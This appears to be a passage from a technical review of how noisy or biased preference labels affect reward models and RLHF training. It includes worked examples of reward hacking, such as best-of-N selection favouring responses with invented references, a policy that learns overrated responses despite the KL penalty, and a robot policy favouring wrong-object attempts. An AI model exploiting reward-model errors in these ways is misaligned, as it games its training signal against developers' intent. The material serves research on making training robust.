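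Two reasonable criteria can give opposite results. Suppose the vehicle starts five moves from the goal. One path moves three steps away and collects three coins, for a total of 0 points. The other moves three steps closer and collects none, for −3 points. The first path is better by 3 points if judged by the points earned so far. The second is better, by 45 points to 42, if judged by the final score when the vehicle then heads straight for the goal. A Bradley-Terry model based on the first criterion predicts that 95 per cent of people prefer the first path, while one based on the second predicts that 95 per cent prefer the second. An algorithm that assumes one criterion when people used the other would treat most of their labels as flipped.

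Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tried to steer people towards either the points earned or the quality of the decisions:

| Change | People per group | Effect on the marks |
|---|---|---|
| Showing the relevant figure for each path | 39 to 43 | Clear shift towards either criterion |
| Teaching people to apply the criterion | 10 | Clear shift towards either criterion |
| Teaching it in one game and testing in another | 10 | Shift only for points earned |
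| Rewording the question | 9 | Small shift, statistically significant only for points earned |

The first change works only if the developer already knows the correct scores, so it mainly shows that people can be influenced. The reworded questions replaced "Which path do you prefer?" with "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" or "Which path reflects better decision-making?". In a version of the game with random outcomes, one reworded question significantly shifted people towards a criterion other than the intended one.

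More consistent marks usually led to better reward models, except when people had learned to judge by points earned. Their marks then fitted the assumed criterion better, but reward models trained on those marks did relatively poorly. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues attribute this to the criterion itself, because under it the marks don't determine the scores well enough.

The study was small and used paths on a grid rather than written answers. For single answers from a language model, these criteria largely coincide. The principle could still apply to disputes over length or format, where annotators may be willing to follow a common rule. On a question like the one about disciplining pets, a common rule would make the marks more consistent, but they would record the developer's values instead of the annotators'.

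## From cleaner labels to better-trained models

Researchers evaluate a partial-label classifier by how often its top label is correct on new examples that resemble the training data. The test for a reward model is harder, because developers use its scores to select new responses or train a language model, and both uses favour responses whose scores are too high. A method can therefore make preference labels cleaner, or a reward model more accurate, without producing a better language model.

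### Equal accuracy, different results

The simplest way to use a reward model is best-of-N selection. A language model writes N responses to a prompt, and the reward model picks the one with the highest score.

Suppose that 2 per cent of a language model's responses contain invented references, and that their quality is three standard deviations below the average. The quality of the other responses follows a bell curve. One reward model makes small errors on all responses, with a standard deviation about an eighth as large as that of quality. Another scores every response perfectly except those with invented references, which it gives the highest scores.

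Both reward models order about 96 per cent of random pairs correctly. The first makes mistakes on close pairs, while the second is wrong on nearly every pair in which exactly one response has invented references. The table shows the average quality, in standard deviations, of the response each model picks.

| Responses per prompt | Scattered errors | Invented references overrated | Chance that the second model picks invented references |
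|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.1 | −0.1 | 2% |
| 10 | 1.5 | 0.7 | 18% |
| 100 | 2.5 | −2.3 | 87% |
| 1,000 | 3.2 | −3.0 | nearly 100% |

Choosing among more responses keeps improving quality when the errors are scattered, but with the concentrated error, quality peaks at about six responses and then collapses. A classifier with a similar blind spot would mislabel 2 per cent of photographs, but those photographs would not become more common. The statistical review *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* likewise notes that accuracy on existing pairs guarantees little once training has moved the policy towards other responses.

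### Which errors average out

Independent label errors tend to produce the scattered kind of reward error. *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) analyses a simple rule that scores each response by the share of its comparisons it wins. If a response should win 60 per cent, its observed share is typically off by 5 percentage points after 100 comparisons and by half a point after 10,000. A bias shared by all annotators changes the 60 per cent itself, so extra comparisons don't remove it.

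Even independent errors average out only where there is enough data. If 100 rare kinds of bad response have five marks each, and each mark has a 30 per cent chance of being flipped, the majority of marks will be wrong for about 16 kinds. Best-of-N selection can then pick responses of the kinds that the reward model overrates. With 50 marks per kind, the chance of a wrong majority falls to about one in a thousand. Iterative Data Smoothing addresses a similar problem with rare comparisons.

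The size of the largest errors matters too. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) treat a score as the sum of true quality and an error. They prove that selecting ever higher scores yields ever higher quality if the errors are independent of quality, extreme errors are very rare, and quality has no upper limit. For example, if quality and error follow bell curves of the same width around zero, responses that score 6 have an average quality of 3. With heavy-tailed errors, where extreme values are less rare, the highest scores come almost entirely from huge errors, so the selected responses are no better on average than unselected ones.

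The penalty for moving away from the reference model may not prevent a policy from learning to give responses that the reward model overrates. Suppose a policy gives a certain response one time in a million, and training raises this to 1 per cent. The Kullback-Leibler divergence is only about 0.08, so the penalty is about 0.04 points when β is 0.5. If the reward model overrates the response by 1,000 points, the average score rises by 10 points.

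Kwa and colleagues looked for heavy tails in two open reward models and found mostly light ones. But they think real errors probably depend on the quality of the response. That dependence is enough to cause failure even if no error is enormous, as in the example with invented references, where the worst responses get the highest scores.

### Selection and policy training

Policy training doesn't search for high scores in the same way as best-of-N selection. It usually relies on policy gradient methods, which sample responses and make those with above-average scores more likely. Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, show that a response's own contribution to its log-probability is proportional to

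current probability × (score − average score)

A greatly overrated response has little effect if the policy almost never produces it. Errors on responses below a certain probability are provably benign, but that threshold shrinks exponentially with training time. The guarantee is therefore of little use for long training, or for a mistake that already appears in 2 per cent of responses.

Some errors even help. In one of their simulations, the best response has a true score of 1, a mediocre one has 0.8 and the rest have −1. If the mediocre response is much more common at the start, the policy first concentrates on it and then improves very slowly. Wrongly scoring the mediocre response −1 lets the policy reach the best response sooner.

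Pairwise accuracy ignores these differences, so it is a poor predictor of training results. Shang and colleagues trained four small language models with each of 13 reward models and treated a separate reward model's scores as the truth. The rank correlation between accuracy and improvement stayed below 0.4 and was negative in some settings. A modified measure doesn't count a wrong order as an error if the worse response still scores below the policy's average. It usually predicted the results better, but its correlations also stayed below 0.4.

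By contrast, *RewardBench 2* (2025) reports that accuracy on its benchmark strongly predicts best-of-N results. In policy training, the outcome also depended on whether the policy and the reward model came from the same model family.

A rising success rate can also hide a rise in one kind of failure, as *CriticHack* (2026) found with robots. Under weak optimisation, an outcome becomes more common if its average score is above the overall average. Suppose a robot succeeds in 40 per cent of attempts, handles the wrong object in 10 per cent and fails in some other way in 50 per cent, with scores of 3, 2.5 and 0 respectively. With β at 2, the best policy succeeds 68 per cent of the time but also handles the wrong object 13 per cent of the time. Under strong optimisation, the policy favours the attempts with the very highest scores. In one of the cases in *CriticHack*, those were wrong-object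 attempts, so they displaced successful ones.

### How label noise affects the trained model

Gao, Alon and Metzler (2024) measured the harm directly in an early study, *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models*. They treated a large reward model's preferences as correct, added errors to them, and used the result to train a small language model with DPO on summarization and dialogue. They then used the same reward model to compare the trained model's answers with those from before DPO.

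At noise rates below 30 per cent, each additional 10 percentage points of noise lowered the win rate by less than 10 points. Above 40 per cent, the same increase lowered it by 20 to 30 points. Training still helped slightly at 45 per cent noise but did harm at 50 per cent. This pattern fits the formula from the analysis of robust DPO, under which training needs about 6 times as much data when 30 per cent of labels are flipped at random, and 100 times as much when 45 per cent are.

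Gao and colleagues tested randomly flipped labels, Bradley-Terry noise and random errors in the scores. All three did similar harm at the same noise rate. None of them consistently favours one kind of response, so the finding does not extend to biases that annotators share.

Keeping only pairs with a large score gap helped against the second and third kinds of noise, which fall mostly on close pairs. This worked even when it removed more than half of the data. It did nothing against random flips, which are as common on clear pairs as on close ones. The filter also used the true scores, which a developer would not have. Using DPO's loss in place of those scores is difficult when preferences are weak. Liang and colleagues calculate that if people prefer the better answer 60 per cent of the time and 30 per cent of labels are flipped, the model's probabilities must be within 4 percentage points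 of their final values before the loss reliably separates correct labels from flips.

The September 2026 study by Aouad and colleagues varied the amount of data instead. A 70-billion-parameter reward model supplied up to 300,000 comparisons for training smaller reward models. For each dataset size M, the researchers searched for the N, up to 8,192, at which best-of-N selection gave the highest true score. The improvement grew roughly in line with √(log M), which rises by only 40 per cent when the data increases 500-fold, from 600 to 300,000 comparisons.

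They then drew the labels from the Bradley-Terry model, which changed 33.6 per cent of them. The trend persisted, but the curve fitted less closely. For the smallest reward model, the curve explained 95 per cent of the variation in the results, down from 99 per cent, and a curve based on log M fitted equally well.

A third of the labels can change without destroying the trend because the errors are independent and mostly affect close pairs, where the wrong choice makes little difference. The fit describes the shape of the curve, so it doesn't show that the results were as good with noise as without it. Aouad and colleagues suspect that noisy labels require more data before the errors average out. They left tests with human preferences and policy training for future work.

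### A Bayesian reward model under random flips

Duan, Rong and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling*, change the reward model instead of the labels. Their model scores each response with a weighted sum of the strengths of many hidden features, using the same weights for every response. Strengths and weights cannot be negative, and training pushes most of them towards zero. They intend this to leave accidental patterns, including those created by wrong labels, with almost no influence on the score.

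The table shows pairwise accuracy in per cent after training on 40,000 pairs, with and without random flips. The training pairs came from the Unified-Feedback dataset, and RewardBench is a separate benchmark.

| Language model and labels | Ordinary, Unified-Feedback | Bayesian, Unified-Feedback | Ordinary, RewardBench | Bayesian, RewardBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2B, original | 68.8 | 74.2 | 64.5 | 72.5 |
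| Gemma 2B, 25% flipped | 66.0 | 71.8 | 61.1 | 67.6 |
| Gemma 2 2B, original | 74.5 | 77.2 | 75.7 | 79.7 |
| Gemma 2 2B, 25% flipped | 71.2 | 74.6 | 67.5 | 80.6 |

The Bayesian model is more accurate in every case, but on Unified-Feedback it has most of its lead even without added flips. With Gemma 2B, for example, the lead is 5.4 points on the original labels and 5.8 with flips. The Bayesian model was also trained with a learning rate five times as high, which may explain part of the difference. At a flip rate of 40 per cent, its lead over ordinary training reached 16.7 points on one test.

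The random-flip tests measured only accuracy. In separate experiments, Duan and colleagues trained two language models against a larger Bayesian reward model and report that average accuracy on eight benchmarks rose by 12.2 and 6.6 points. However, their individual benchmark scores before training average 67.5 and 62.1 per cent, not the printed 62.8 and 55.7, which reduces the gains to 7.5 and 0.2 points. Two question-answering benchmarks account for nearly all of the 7.5-point gain.

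A small human test is more encouraging. Two experts compared 50 pairs of answers from the first language model before and after training. On average, they preferred the new answer in 51 per cent of pairs and the old one in 31 per cent.

### Cleaning methods compared after training

*Clean First, Align Later* (Yeh and Li, 2025) compared 13 ways of cleaning preference data by training Llama-3-8B with DPO on each cleaned dataset. One method flags a pair if more than half of six public reward models disagree with its label. Another flags the pairs with the lowest preference strength, averaged over eight reward models trained on the same data. The table shows the average score that a separate reward model gave each trained language model's answers.

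| Treatment of flagged pairs | Anthropic's comparisons | UltraFeedback | PKU-SafeRLHF | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No cleaning | 6.00 | 4.11 | 6.32 | 6.51 |
| Committee, remove | 7.29 | 4.25 | 8.48 | 6.83 |
| Committee, reverse | 7.01 | 4.03 | 3.18 | 5.46 |
| Preference strength, remove | 6.33 | 3.89 | 6.48 | 6.53 |
| Preference strength, reverse | 5.25 | 4.11 | 6.13 | 5.21 |

Removing the pairs flagged by the committee helped on all four datasets. Reversing their labels helped on only one and did a lot of harm on PKU-SafeRLHF. To find out why, Yeh and Li read 50 flagged and 50 unflagged pairs from HelpSteer2. Many flagged pairs had poor prompts, such as a bare greeting or a request to describe products with no information about them. Both answers were usually generic or made up, so neither label was very useful. Some other flagged labels were correct, so reversing them introduced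 errors.

Their second measure sometimes contradicted the first. GPT-4o compared answers from models trained on cleaned and original data, and Yeh and Li counted how often the cleaned version won or tied. On PKU-SafeRLHF, reversing the labels the committee flagged halved the average score but still gave a win-or-tie rate of 55 per cent. Because ties count as successes, the cleaned version may have lost more comparisons than it won. If two equally good models tied on a fifth of prompts, each would get 60 per cent. The rates also come from only 200 prompts per dataset.

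For methods that require a removal rate, the main results use whichever of four rates performed best on each dataset. A developer would have to choose the rate without knowing the results, so these figures are probably optimistic.

### Checking a method without clean labels

Choosing a method on a small validation set is a form of best-of-N selection. Suppose 20 equally good methods each agree with about 74 per cent of validation marks. With 500 marks, each figure would typically vary by about 2 points by chance. If these variations were independent, the top-scoring method would look almost 4 points better than average. The winner's score therefore needs to be confirmed on new data.

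A shared bias can make validation favour the wrong method even with unlimited data. Suppose the longer answer is better in 70 per cent of pairs, and one reward model always picks the longer answer. Another, corrected model is right on 95 per cent of the pairs where the longer answer is better and on 80 per cent of the others.

| Test labels | Always picks the longer answer | Corrected model |
|---|---|---|
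| All correct | 70% | 91% |
| 20% flipped at random | 62% | 74% |
| Annotators choose the longer answer in 95% of pairs where it is better and 80% of the others | 91% | 73% |

Only the length bias reverses the ranking. PLENCH's finding that validation without clean labels usually works may therefore not hold for biased preference marks.

An automatic judge can have the same problem. In the best-of-N test by Duan and colleagues, the judge was a reward model trained on Unified-Feedback, like the reward models it was judging, so it could have learned the same biases. Yeh and Li used GPT-4o as both a cleaning tool and a judge, although they also used a separate reward model and found high agreement with human judgments on 50 examples.

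Experts can compare two reward models with a few hundred careful judgments, because they only need to judge pairs that the models order differently. Suppose there are 600 such pairs in a test set of 10,000. If experts check a random 100 and agree with the new model on 65, its accuracy is higher by about 0.06 × (65% − 35%), or 1.8 percentage points. The experts should not know which model chose which answer, and they must not share the annotators' bias.

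Repeated annotation gives an upper limit on how often an accurate reward model should agree with ordinary marks. If one answer is always better and annotators independently make mistakes 10 per cent of the time, a perfect reward model agrees with 90 per cent of new marks. A model that agrees with 93 per cent on a large test set has probably learned a mistake that the annotators share. Asking the same group to annotate again can't reveal which answers that mistake affects.

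Audits of changed labels need a reasonably large sample too. If 60 of 100 randomly chosen reversals were right, the true share could be from about 50 to 70 per cent, and at 50 per cent the method would have introduced as many errors as it fixed. Auditors should also see some unchanged labels and have the option to answer that neither response is acceptable. Otherwise they would miss the poor prompts that Yeh and Li found.

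The final test is to train language models that differ only in the reward model. *EnGRICH* (2026) did this, using the same prompts, starting model and settings for every run, and evaluators independent of the reward models. The evaluation should also cover side effects, such as refusals of harmless requests, which the safety tests of CleanRM and SelectiveRM did not measure.

It also helps to read the responses that the reward model scores highest. In the example with invented references, experts who read the best-of-100 responses to ten prompts would probably find such references in eight or nine of the responses, even though the reward model orders 96 per cent of random pairs correctly.
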